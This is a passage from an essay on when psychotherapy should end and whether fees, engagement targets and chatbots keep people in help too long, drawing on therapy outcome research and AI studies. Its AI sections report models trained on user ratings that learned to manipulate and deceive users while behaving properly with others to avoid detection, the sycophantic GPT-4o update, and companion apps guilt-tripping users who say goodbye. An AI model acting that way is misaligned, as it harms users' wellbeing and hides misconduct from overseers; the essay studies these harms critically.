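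Reliance is also objectionable when it crowds out other relationships. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that patients might come to undervalue friends and family once they have a professional to talk to, much as people in couples tend to play down the appeal of other possible partners. Their data offer little support for this. Patients who saw fewer alternatives to treatment reported less support from friends and family, but the correlation was only 0.12. This weak result for therapy isn't much reassurance about chatbots, though, because therapy takes up an hour or two a week and a chatbot can fill every evening. If Colin stopped answering his daughter's Sunday calls because the chatbot was easier to talk to, even a firm believer in his right to choose should worry, since he would need her if the service closed.

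## Whether anyone can tell that a client has stopped benefiting

Owen is the farm mechanic whose depression has not lifted in 14 months. His psychologist must end the treatment once it is unlikely to help, and so has to recognise when that is the case. The psychologist could judge by the number of sessions, his own impression of Owen's progress, or Owen's questionnaire scores. The scores seem to be the best guide of the three, but even they can't show how Owen would be doing without therapy.

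### Counting sessions

In 1986 the psychologist Kenneth Howard and his colleagues treated therapy like a drug, with each session as one dose. According to *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies* (Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett, 2019), they pooled 2,431 cases from 15 studies to estimate what share of clients had improved after a given number of sessions. *Dose-Effect Relationship in Routine Outpatient Psychotherapy* (Stulz, Lutz and colleagues, 2013) gives the results as 30% after two sessions, 41% after four, 53% after eight and 75% after 26.

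Researchers call this pattern of slowing improvement the dose-response model. By Howard's figures, the first two sessions add about 15 percentage points each, and each session between the eighth and the 26th adds just over one. If the model also describes individual clients, each session does less for Owen than the one before, and at some point the likely gain is no longer worth the fee. Howard's group suggested 26 sessions as a sensible limit, but *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* points out that the group did not think clients had gained everything they could by then.

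The right limit depends heavily on what counts as improvement. *Patient-focused research* (2001), in which Michael Lambert and colleagues analyzed data from more than 10,000 patients, used a stricter test than Howard's. It took 21 sessions for half of the patients to pass and, according to Stulz and colleagues, 35 sessions for 70% to pass. A clinic that adopted Howard's limit but Lambert's definition of success would end therapy too early for many people.

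### Leaving when well enough

The rival explanation, which researchers call the good-enough level model, is that clients stay until they feel well enough and then leave. This can produce Howard's curve even if no client's progress slows down. Suppose each of 90 clients improves at a steady pace, but 30 need four sessions to get better, 30 need ten and 30 need 25. The curve flattens because the faster clients finish first. A third have improved by session four and two-thirds by session ten, but the last third take another 15 sessions.

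*Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The study covered 1,472 primary care clients who had started therapy with scores in the clinical range and finished as planned after one to 12 sessions. Of those who had one session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who had 12. Recovery meant a reliable improvement that took the client's score into the normal range.

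These figures don't mean that one session works better than 12, because clients who recover quickly can agree to stop quickly, while those with stubborn problems continue. The study also left out everyone who dropped out, including people who left because therapy wasn't helping them.

The two models support different rules for stopping. If every client's gains shrink on roughly the same schedule, a high session count is a reason to stop, and a clinic could reasonably set one limit for everybody. If clients improve at different speeds, the count is a much weaker guide, and the therapist has to follow each client's progress. A client who is still improving slowly at session 30 may have good reason to continue, and one who reached her goals at session five should probably finish.

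In the good-enough level model, clients tend to leave once they are well enough, but some stay. Marian's sleep and panic had recovered by March, and she was still coming in November, so a therapist can't count on her to leave when she is well enough. The model is also little help with Owen, who may never reach a level he considers good enough with this treatment.

### What later studies found

Later research supports parts of both models. Stulz and colleagues examined 6,375 clients, nearly all at American college counselling centres, who filled in a questionnaire before each session. The researchers grouped clients by total number of sessions and tracked each group over time. Average improvement slowed in every group, so the flattening curve does not come only from mixing fast and slow clients. But clients who had shorter therapies also improved faster, as the good-enough level model predicts.

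Stulz and colleagues found the opposite trend to Barkham's in recovery rates. About 32% of clients who had three sessions recovered, rising to 63% of those who had 18 to 20, then falling to just under half of those who had more. They warn therapists not to treat slowing progress as a reason to stop, since clients who stayed longer were more likely to have recovered by the end.

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature*, offer a convincing explanation for the conflict. They reviewed 15 studies and could pool five, which showed no clear overall link between the number of sessions and recovery. Longer therapy went with less recovery in the three studies that counted only planned endings (a correlation of −0.63), but with more recovery in the two that did not separate planned from unplanned endings (0.47). Dropouts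 probably account for much of this difference. They tend to leave early and unrecovered, so including them makes short therapy look less effective. The two sets of studies also came from different countries, so the definition of an ending may not fully explain the difference.

Owen's psychologist can't use a correlation of this kind to predict what ten more sessions would do, because clients and therapists chose when to stop. Only one study in the review assigned the length of therapy at random. In 1996 Barkham and colleagues gave 212 people, most of them depressed, either eight or 16 sessions. By the eighth session, those whose therapy was ending had improved more on a depression questionnaire than those who were halfway through, though not on a measure of problems with other people. Knowing that the end is near may help some clients improve faster, as Freud believed his deadline had done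 for Pankejeff. If so, a therapist who sets no end date could be slowing the progress he is trying to judge.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of ordinary services and concluded that most people who respond to therapy do so within four to 26 sessions. They recommend a formal review at session four of guided self-help and at session eight of conventional therapy. They think clients who have not reliably improved by session 26 probably won't. But none of the studies had a control group, and many of the clinics limited how long clients could stay, which would make recoveries after session 26 rare. The Canadian depression guidelines, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, suggest 12 to 16 sessions for most patients but note that the relationship between the number of sessions and improvement "remains unclear".

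Early results can also mislead. *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom severity during psychological therapy* followed 16,258 patients and found three groups that began with similarly severe symptoms. One improved fast, one improved gradually and one did not improve at all. A therapist could not have told them apart by their initial severity, and the gradual group may have looked unresponsive for the first few weeks. A strict rule to end therapy if a client had not improved by session eight would have stopped treatment for some of them before they recovered.

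Session counts are therefore useful for deciding when to review a case, but they are a poor basis for ending it, except perhaps after a very long time. Owen has had about 60 weekly sessions, well beyond the range in which most recoveries happen, so his psychologist has good reason to doubt that more of the same therapy will cure him.

### Trusting the therapist

Therapists can fail to predict which clients will get worse, even though they know far more about a client than the number of sessions. In 2005 Hannan and colleagues asked therapists which of their clients would end up worse than they started. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the therapists named three clients out of 550, and that 40 had deteriorated by the end of therapy. The therapists had therefore missed at least 37 of the 40.

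The therapists' overall accuracy was high, about the same as if they had predicted that no client would get worse. Deterioration is uncommon, so that prediction would have been right for about 93% of clients. But a therapist who always expects improvement will never think that the duty to stop applies.

Therapists also tend to rate their own work highly. Walfish and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of self-assessment bias in mental health providers*, surveyed 129 professionals. A quarter placed their own skill at the 90th percentile or above, and none considered themselves below average. Respondents may have been better than average, but hardly to that extent.

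This optimism seems to persist as therapists get to know their clients. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists estimated at sessions one, five and ten how likely each client was to improve. Those who received no information about their clients' scores were too optimistic all three times. Ten sessions give a therapist plenty of time to see that a client isn't improving, so lack of time can't be the main explanation.

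Research by Lambert's group suggests that patients are more likely than their therapists to recognise that therapy is failing, according to *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*. But a client who recognises this may still keep coming. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* lists reasons why therapy continues without progress. Patients stay because they fear getting worse or feel supported, and therapists continue because they don't want to disappoint them or admit that the treatment is achieving too little. Owen could privately think that therapy is useless and still be afraid to lose the only person he talks to about suicide.

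All this weakens the psychologists' rule in practice, because an optimistic therapist may sincerely never find it "reasonably clear" that a client is unlikely to benefit. Psychologists are also judged on what they should have known, but a complaints panel can apply that test more easily if there was evidence the psychologist should have looked at, such as a set of scores.

### A questionnaire at every session

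Progress feedback gives therapists such scores. The client answers a short questionnaire before each session, and the therapist sees the result straight away. More advanced systems compare it with an expected recovery curve, which shows how earlier clients typically progressed. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the system alerts the therapist that the case is "not on track". Some systems then help the therapist find the problem, for example with extra questions about the client's motivation or relationship with the therapist.

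An alert is a reason to review the case and perhaps change the treatment, not an instruction to end it. The cause may lie outside therapy. *Why do patients go off track?* found that life events, low motivation and suicidal thoughts predicted later deterioration, while the quality of the relationship with the therapist did not. If Owen's score fell in March, his psychologist should ask about the letter from the insurer before concluding that the sessions had started to harm him.

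Feedback helps, though usually not by much. De Jong and colleagues report the following effects, where *d* is the difference between clients with and without feedback, measured in standard deviations.

| Clients and type of feedback | Effect on symptoms (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All clients | 0.15 |
| Clients who were not on track | 0.17 |
| Clients who were not on track, with extra tools for the therapist | 0.35 to 0.49 |

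The first two figures come from the largest meta-analysis, which covers 58 studies, and the third combines results from two meta-analyses. An effect of 0.15 means the average client with feedback does better than about 56% of clients without it. Feedback also modestly reduced dropout. These gains are small, but a questionnaire costs very little, so feedback is probably worth having even if the true effect is somewhat smaller.

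The true benefit of feedback may well be smaller. In most of the trials, researchers judged success with the same questionnaire that therapists discussed with clients, so clients may have learned to report progress on it. Many trials were also too small to detect such modest effects reliably. But some therapists barely looked at the results, which would make feedback appear less useful than it is.

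The evidence is least encouraging for the most severely ill people. De Jong and colleagues cite studies of severe mood disorders and of inpatients with personality disorders in which feedback did not help and may sometimes have done harm. Alerts can be demoralising if nobody suggests how to respond. Owen's psychologist, the only one in his county, might learn each week that Owen is not on track and have no colleague to ask for advice.

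These trials mostly tested whether clients got better, not whether therapists ended hopeless treatments sooner. The trial of therapists' expectations comes closer to testing the latter. By session ten, therapists who had alerts and extra tools had become less optimistic, which brought their predictions nearer to their clients' results. A therapist with realistic expectations is more likely to bring up stopping, but researchers would need to record when and why therapy ended to find out whether this happens.

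The American Psychological Association's December 2024 draft code would give psychologists a stronger reason to keep such records. Under its Standard 1.01(c), they demonstrate competence through "assessment of their work and measurement of outcomes and effectiveness", so a psychologist who never measured results could face a complaint if the final code keeps this standard. However, the clause does not specify an instrument or a schedule. A psychologist could average scores across all clients once a year and claim to comply without noticing that Owen had made no progress. The drafters could fix this by asking psychologists to review each client's results at agreed points.

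### When a change in score is real

Scores go up and down for trivial reasons, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question. Therapists therefore need to know how big a change has to be before they take it seriously. In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published what became the usual method, the reliable change index:

RCI = (score after − score before) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

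SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurement error. Multiplying SD by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in a single score. The formula includes √2 because the client fills in the questionnaire twice, and both scores contain error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, measurement error alone would produce a change that large only about 5% of the time.

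Suppose Ruth, the teacher with recurrent depression, fills in the Behavioral Health Measure, the questionnaire that Stulz and colleagues used. Her score is the average of 20 answers about the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 4 where higher is better. Scores below 2.94 are more typical of people who need treatment. Stulz and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.47, from a sample of adults in the community, and a reliability of 0.91. Ruth scores 2.10 at her first session and 2.65 at her twelfth.

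1. Her score has risen by 2.65 − 2.10 = 0.55.
2. The typical error in one score is 0.47 × √(1 − 0.91) = 0.47 × 0.30 = 0.141.
3. The typical error in the difference between two scores is 0.141 × √2 = 0.199.
4. Her reliable change index is 0.55 / 0.199 = 2.76.

Ruth has reliably improved, since 2.76 is above 1.96. On this questionnaire, any rise of at least 0.39 would count as reliable improvement. But she hasn't recovered, because 2.65 is still below the cut-off of 2.94. Her therapist would have good grounds to continue therapy.

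The answer depends on which reliability figure the therapist uses. The 0.91 describes how closely people's answers to the different questions agree on a single occasion. The same questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 when researchers compare people's scores on two occasions. With that figure the index falls to 1.85, and Ruth no longer counts as reliably improved, though her answers are the same. The lower figure may suit therapy better because it allows for ordinary good and bad weeks, but it can also count real changes between the two occasions as error. A clinic should choose one figure in advance and keep to it.

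The index is also much better at confirming change than at ruling it out. A client who has truly improved by 0.20 would pass the 0.39 threshold only about one time in six. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites research in which 56% of patients in ordinary services showed no reliable change and another 8% reliably got worse. Some of the 56% had probably gained nothing and others a little, but the index doesn't distinguish them. A therapist who reads "no reliable change" as "no benefit" will stop some treatments that are working slowly. If he has scores from every session, he can reduce this risk by looking at the trend over several weeks instead of comparing two scores.

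### Why a flat score does not settle whether to stop

Suppose Owen scored 1.80 when he started and scores 1.86 now. His reliable change index is 0.3, far below 1.96, and his weekly scores in between show no trend. His psychologist can be fairly sure that Owen is no better on this questionnaire than he was 14 months ago.

But Owen may still be better off than he would have been without therapy, and we can't tell from his score of 1.86. If he would have fallen to 1.30 on his own, therapy has left him 0.56 points better off, almost as much as the 0.58 points that the average client in Stulz and colleagues' sample gained between the first session and the last. If he would have stayed at 1.86 anyway, therapy has done nothing. If he would have reached 2.40 by trying medication instead, he has missed a good year by staying in therapy.

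Improvement is ambiguous for the same reason. People often seek therapy when they are at their worst, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. Ruth's therapist can be more confident that she is better than that he caused the improvement.

Expected recovery curves don't solve this problem, because they come from clients who were in therapy. The psychologist can use a curve to see that Owen is doing worse than most treated people who started where he did, but not to see how Owen would do without therapy. Trials can compare groups with and without treatment, as the maintenance therapy trials did by stopping sessions for some patients, but they give only an average.

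Owen's psychologist can still gather some evidence by asking how Owen was doing in the two years before therapy. A steady decline that stopped within a few weeks of the first session would suggest that the sessions are preventing him from getting worse. He could also look for changes the questionnaire might miss. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own accounts, found that people can function worse and feel utterly depleted without this showing in their symptom scores. Owen may be back to repairing combines all day, or he may have stopped opening his post. Either would matter more than a change of 0.06.

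The most direct test would be to meet less often for a couple of months and keep using the questionnaire. If Owen's scores fell, rose again when weekly sessions resumed, and followed the same pattern when the test was repeated, the sessions would very probably be helping. A single fall would prove little, because a bad harvest or a row at home might have caused it. But the test is least safe for the clients about whom therapists most need the answer. Owen thinks about suicide most weeks, and it would be hard to defend giving him fewer appointments to see whether he gets worse.

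A safer test would be to replace the therapy but keep the brief weekly safety meetings. If Owen's scores rise within a few months of starting medication or a different therapy, the old treatment was probably not the best available to him. If they don't, the psychologist has lost little by trying.

He doesn't need proof to act, because the standard is only what is reasonably clear. After 14 months without progress, it is reasonably clear that this treatment won't cure Owen's depression, but much less clear that the weekly contact does him no good.

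## Whether fees and engagement targets keep people in help too long

Marian's psychologist earns $150 each Thursday that Marian comes and nothing when she doesn't. The company that runs Colin's late-night chatbot earns more if he keeps subscribing or sees more adverts. The money can matter even if neither is cynical, because people readily believe that others still need their help when they are paid to give it. The conflict of interest is probably harder to contain in AI companies, mainly because software, unlike a therapist, has no limit on its hours.

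### How payment affects therapists

A therapist who charges by the session loses income when a client leaves, and the loss depends on how long the hour stays empty. If Marian's psychologist has a waiting list, he might fill her Thursday hour within two weeks and lose $300. If it takes him three months, he loses nearly $2,000. Therapists who have trouble finding clients therefore have a stronger financial reason to keep the ones they have. New clients also take more work at the start, so even a busy therapist may prefer to keep Marian.

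Other arrangements weaken this incentive or reverse it. A salaried therapist earns the same whichever client they see. A clinic that caps treatment at 12 sessions sets the limit in advance, and a therapist in a public service with a long waiting list is under pressure to finish. A service that receives a fixed sum per client does best financially if clients leave early. These arrangements would have ended Marian's Thursday sessions long ago, but they would also cut off a client who needed 20 sessions to recover. The English NHS programme counts two sessions as a course, so a manager who has to report completed courses has little reason to worry about someone who leaves after the second.

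Paying clinicians per visit can lead them to schedule more visits. In a 1987 experiment, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin randomly assigned trainee doctors at a children's clinic to receive either a salary or a fee for each visit. Over nine months, the doctors on fees scheduled about 30% more visits per patient. Some of these went beyond the official recommendations for healthy children, but the doctors on fees also missed fewer recommended visits.

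Therapists might respond more strongly than these doctors, because no official schedule sets how many sessions Marian should have. A fair test would have to randomise how therapists are paid, as Hickson and colleagues did with doctors. Comparing private practices with public clinics would not be enough, because private clients may be richer, less ill or want a different kind of therapy, and any of these could explain a longer course.

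Most courses of therapy are too short for fees to have prolonged them much. The financial incentive to continue matters mostly for people like Marian, who are well, pay for their own sessions and enjoy them.

### What holds therapists back

Marian's psychologist can see perhaps 25 people a week. If he keeps her, he may have to turn away a man with panic attacks who rang on Monday. Even a purely selfish therapist would gain nothing by making all his former clients need him, because he could not fit them in. Marian sees him for one hour a week, so she has to manage the other 167 hours without him.

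The fee is a check, because it gives Marian a regular reason to ask whether the sessions are worth it. The psychologist also has a professional duty to put her interests first, and he could lose his licence for exploiting her. The threat of losing his licence is a weaker check than it sounds, because contented clients rarely complain.

Few of these limits apply to a chatbot. It can talk to Colin and a million other people at eleven at night, and nobody is waiting for his place. Each conversation costs the company some money for computing, but a user who pays a few dollars a month has little reason to ask whether he still needs the service.

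### How AI companies earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage-based fees from software developers, and advertising. The company began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user has responded to.

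The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said adverts were bringing in $3 billion a year at the rate reached after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

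With more than a billion weekly users, that comes to at most $3 per user a year, though the figure is higher for those who see adverts. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI therefore has much more to gain from making Colin a long-term subscriber than from keeping him typing until midnight.

Subscriptions and adverts give companies different reasons to keep users engaged. A subscriber pays the same whether he sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and the thousand cost more to answer, so the company wants him to renew but not necessarily to send more messages. An advert earns money only when somebody sees it, so a free user brings in more revenue the more he chats.

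OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Before introducing adverts, it published principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But in the 2025 statement, OpenAI also said that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", and it takes regular return as a sign that the product is useful.

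This is believable because it fits how the company earns most from each user. But it does not rule out dependence. Ines's calls to her brother took two minutes a fortnight, and she still couldn't face the motorway without them. A user who can no longer make any decision without consulting ChatGPT for five minutes would be an ideal subscriber, and would barely show up in a measure of time spent.

Companion apps have more to gain from emotional attachment. Of the six apps examined in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), five sold premium extras and three carried adverts. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) cites a man who paid $10,000 for extras from a virtual girlfriend app. Figueroa wants a ban on undisclosed promotion within affectionate conversations, because users think they are confiding in a companion when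 someone is selling to them.

OpenAI labels its adverts, separates them from the answers, and does not show them near conversations about health or mental health. Colin's conversation about his wife's dementia should therefore earn OpenAI no advertising money directly. But it could bring him back the next day to ask about stairlifts, and OpenAI could show him adverts then.

### How a target changes a chatbot

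A chatbot can end up keeping Colin up late without anyone telling it to. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. Suppose a company gives 100,000 people version A, which tends to end late conversations by suggesting sleep, and another 100,000 version B, which asks one more question. A week later, 61,000 version A users and 61,600 version B users have come back. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the company keeps version B.

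Colin had version B. He stayed up until half past midnight and snapped at his wife at breakfast, but the test did not record that. Everyone at the company may have meant well, but they kept the version with the better number, and next month they will do the same with another small change.

This example is invented, but OpenAI does seem to have used return rates to guide real decisions. According to The Decoder's account of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT.

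A company can also use user ratings in training by including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down on replies in the reward. The model then learns to give answers that earn a thumbs-up, which are often correct and helpful but sometimes just agreeable.

Training of this kind is usually myopic, meaning that it rewards each reply only for its immediate result, and not for making Colin need the model next month. But if the company then chooses between trained models by their return rates, longer-term effects matter again, because the company will tend to choose a model that happened to make people need it.

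#### From the laboratory to ChatGPT

In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included a therapy-like chat. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get good ratings. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the harmful behaviour.

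The experiment used simulated users and models that were small by current standards, so it showed only what could happen. Within six months, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a product that 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

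Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the update. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it. The Decoder reports that the winning version had done well because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned against releasing it.

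OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode does show that a product can be harmful even when its user ratings and test results are good. OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was so blatant. It might well have kept a subtler change that raised return rates by half a percentage point. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but a dependent user may be satisfied for years.

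### Whether flattery brings people back

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly tested the link between flattery and users coming back. They first gave 11 language models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so current figures may differ.

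The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done.

| Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
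| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower |
| Rating of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People preferred the flattering chatbot, which made them less likely to mend a relationship. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the advice and others that an AI had. Those told it was AI trusted the advice less, but the flattery swayed them just as much. A notice that they were talking to software would probably not have protected them.

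The 13% difference in willingness to return is weaker evidence of dependence than the paper's title implies. It amounts to about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and it measures what people said they would do just after one conversation. Nobody checked whether they came back, or whether they had become less able to handle a quarrel alone. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of the chatbot that told people off rather than attraction to the flattering one.

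Even so, a small effect can decide which version a company keeps. In the invented A/B test, a gap of 0.6 percentage points was enough. If flattery raises the return rate by even a tenth of what people predicted, a company that chooses versions by return rate will keep choosing the flattering one unless something else in the process counts against it.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

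People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, unlike with a website. De Freitas and colleagues found that between 11% and 23% of conversations in three collections included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell is useful to researchers because it shows that the user wants to stop, so anything the app does next to keep them there goes against their stated wish.

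The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Common manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too early or that the companion would suffer without them.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
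|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no extras at the time. It shows that a companion app can let people leave, but one app is not enough to show that the business model made the difference.

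The figures also don't show that anyone designed the manipulation. On several apps the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters themselves. A character may beg people to stay because someone wrote it to be jealous, though a company that tracks engagement has little reason to fix this.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

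| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to give up the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
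| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was the teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them six times as long as a friendly farewell. A follow-up with 1,160 people found the same effect even after five minutes of chat. Those who received the teaser reported about as much enjoyment as those who did not, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained only a small part of the extra time, about six or seven seconds in the follow-up. Some people replied in anger, and many seemed too polite to leave. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave.

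Staying an extra 82 seconds is not dependence, and most participants did leave. They were also new to the companion, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. The experiments are better evidence that engagement measures can be misleading, because a company looking only at its logs would have seen longer conversations and more messages, and might have concluded that people liked the product more.

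#### Whether competition corrects this

Users could respond to manipulative apps by leaving, and those who read the clingiest replies said they would be more likely to do so. But the teaser, which worked best, put nobody off. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation. But participants in his own data rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding enough to leave.

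Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, doubts that any company can fix the problem alone, because a company that builds a less addictive companion loses users to those that don't. The experiments support this more for subtle tactics than for crude ones. A company would probably lose little by removing the pleading and the arm-grabbing, and might keep more customers. But it would need another reason to give up the teaser, such as the legal limits that some lawmakers have begun to set.

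### Perhaps people return because it helps

The best argument for measuring a chatbot by its return rate is that people usually come back to things that are good for them. Few people would see weekly library visits as a sign of dependence. If someone opens the chatbot every night because it calms them down after a hard day, their return is a sign that it works, and a company that tried to reduce their visits could take away something that helps them.

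This defence is correct that a high return rate isn't evidence of harm, but the rate isn't evidence of benefit either, because value and dependence both bring people back. To tell the two apart, a company would have to collect other information, not just measure return more precisely.

| What to measure | Suggests value | Suggests dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Why people come back | New goals, or a problem that continues anyway | Decisions they used to make alone |
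| How they feel about the time afterwards | Mostly glad they spent it | They often meant to stop sooner |
| Sleep, friends and other help | Steady or better | Shrinking as use grows |
| How they cope when the service is down | At least as well as they would have without ever using it | Worse than they would have without ever using it |

The last row is the most informative and the hardest to fill in. If Colin has a miserable week during an outage, he may be missing something useful rather than showing dependence. We couldn't tell which by comparing him with carers who have never used a chatbot, since the loneliest carers may be the most likely to start using one.

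An experiment could come closer to an answer. A company could randomly give consenting new users either its usual chatbot or one never tuned to raise ratings or return visits. After three months, it would switch both off for two weeks and ask people how they were sleeping, whom they had talked to and how they had handled their problems. Suppose people with the usual chatbot had come back more often. If they then coped at least as well as the other group, the extra visits were probably doing them good, or at least no harm. If they coped worse, the tuning had made them dependent. A third group with no chatbot would show whether either version was better than nothing. The company would have to exclude people at risk of suicide, who should not lose support for the sake of a study, so the results would provide little evidence about them.

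Researchers have begun to run trials lasting weeks, but they usually can't vary how a company trains its model. Companies can, and they already divide their users into groups for A/B tests. The firm in the hypothetical test had 200,000 people in two groups, and a month later it could have asked a few thousand of them how they were sleeping.

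## Whether AI chatbots make people dependent

Experiments show that people can end up less able to do a task alone if a chatbot did it for them while they were learning. It is much less clear whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent. Some users say they can't get through the day without one, and heavier users tend to be lonelier, but they may use chatbots more because they were already lonely. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, but relatively few have done so for longer than a single conversation.

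### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported one of the larger trials in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

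The researchers detected no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four measures. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported that voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. Many people still quote the earlier version, but the revised one does not support the idea that a warm voice makes people dependent within a month.

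People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the measures, whichever group they were in. Critics of chatbots usually cite this result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how long anyone chatted. Colin, the carer who talks to a chatbot at night, probably talks longer after a bad day with his wife. He would then look both lonelier and more attached to the chatbot even if it had no effect on him. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also reported more dependence, but that is only a correlation too.

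The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more dependent. Five minutes a day is also much less than Colin's evenings. A better test of heavy use would randomly assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour, though many would probably not stick to their assigned time.

### Companions over three weeks and over a year

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did compare a chatbot with another activity. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

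This result counts against the view that AI companions are addictive by nature. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this field are smaller than that. The participants also used a companion because researchers asked them to, and someone who downloads one after a divorce may react differently.

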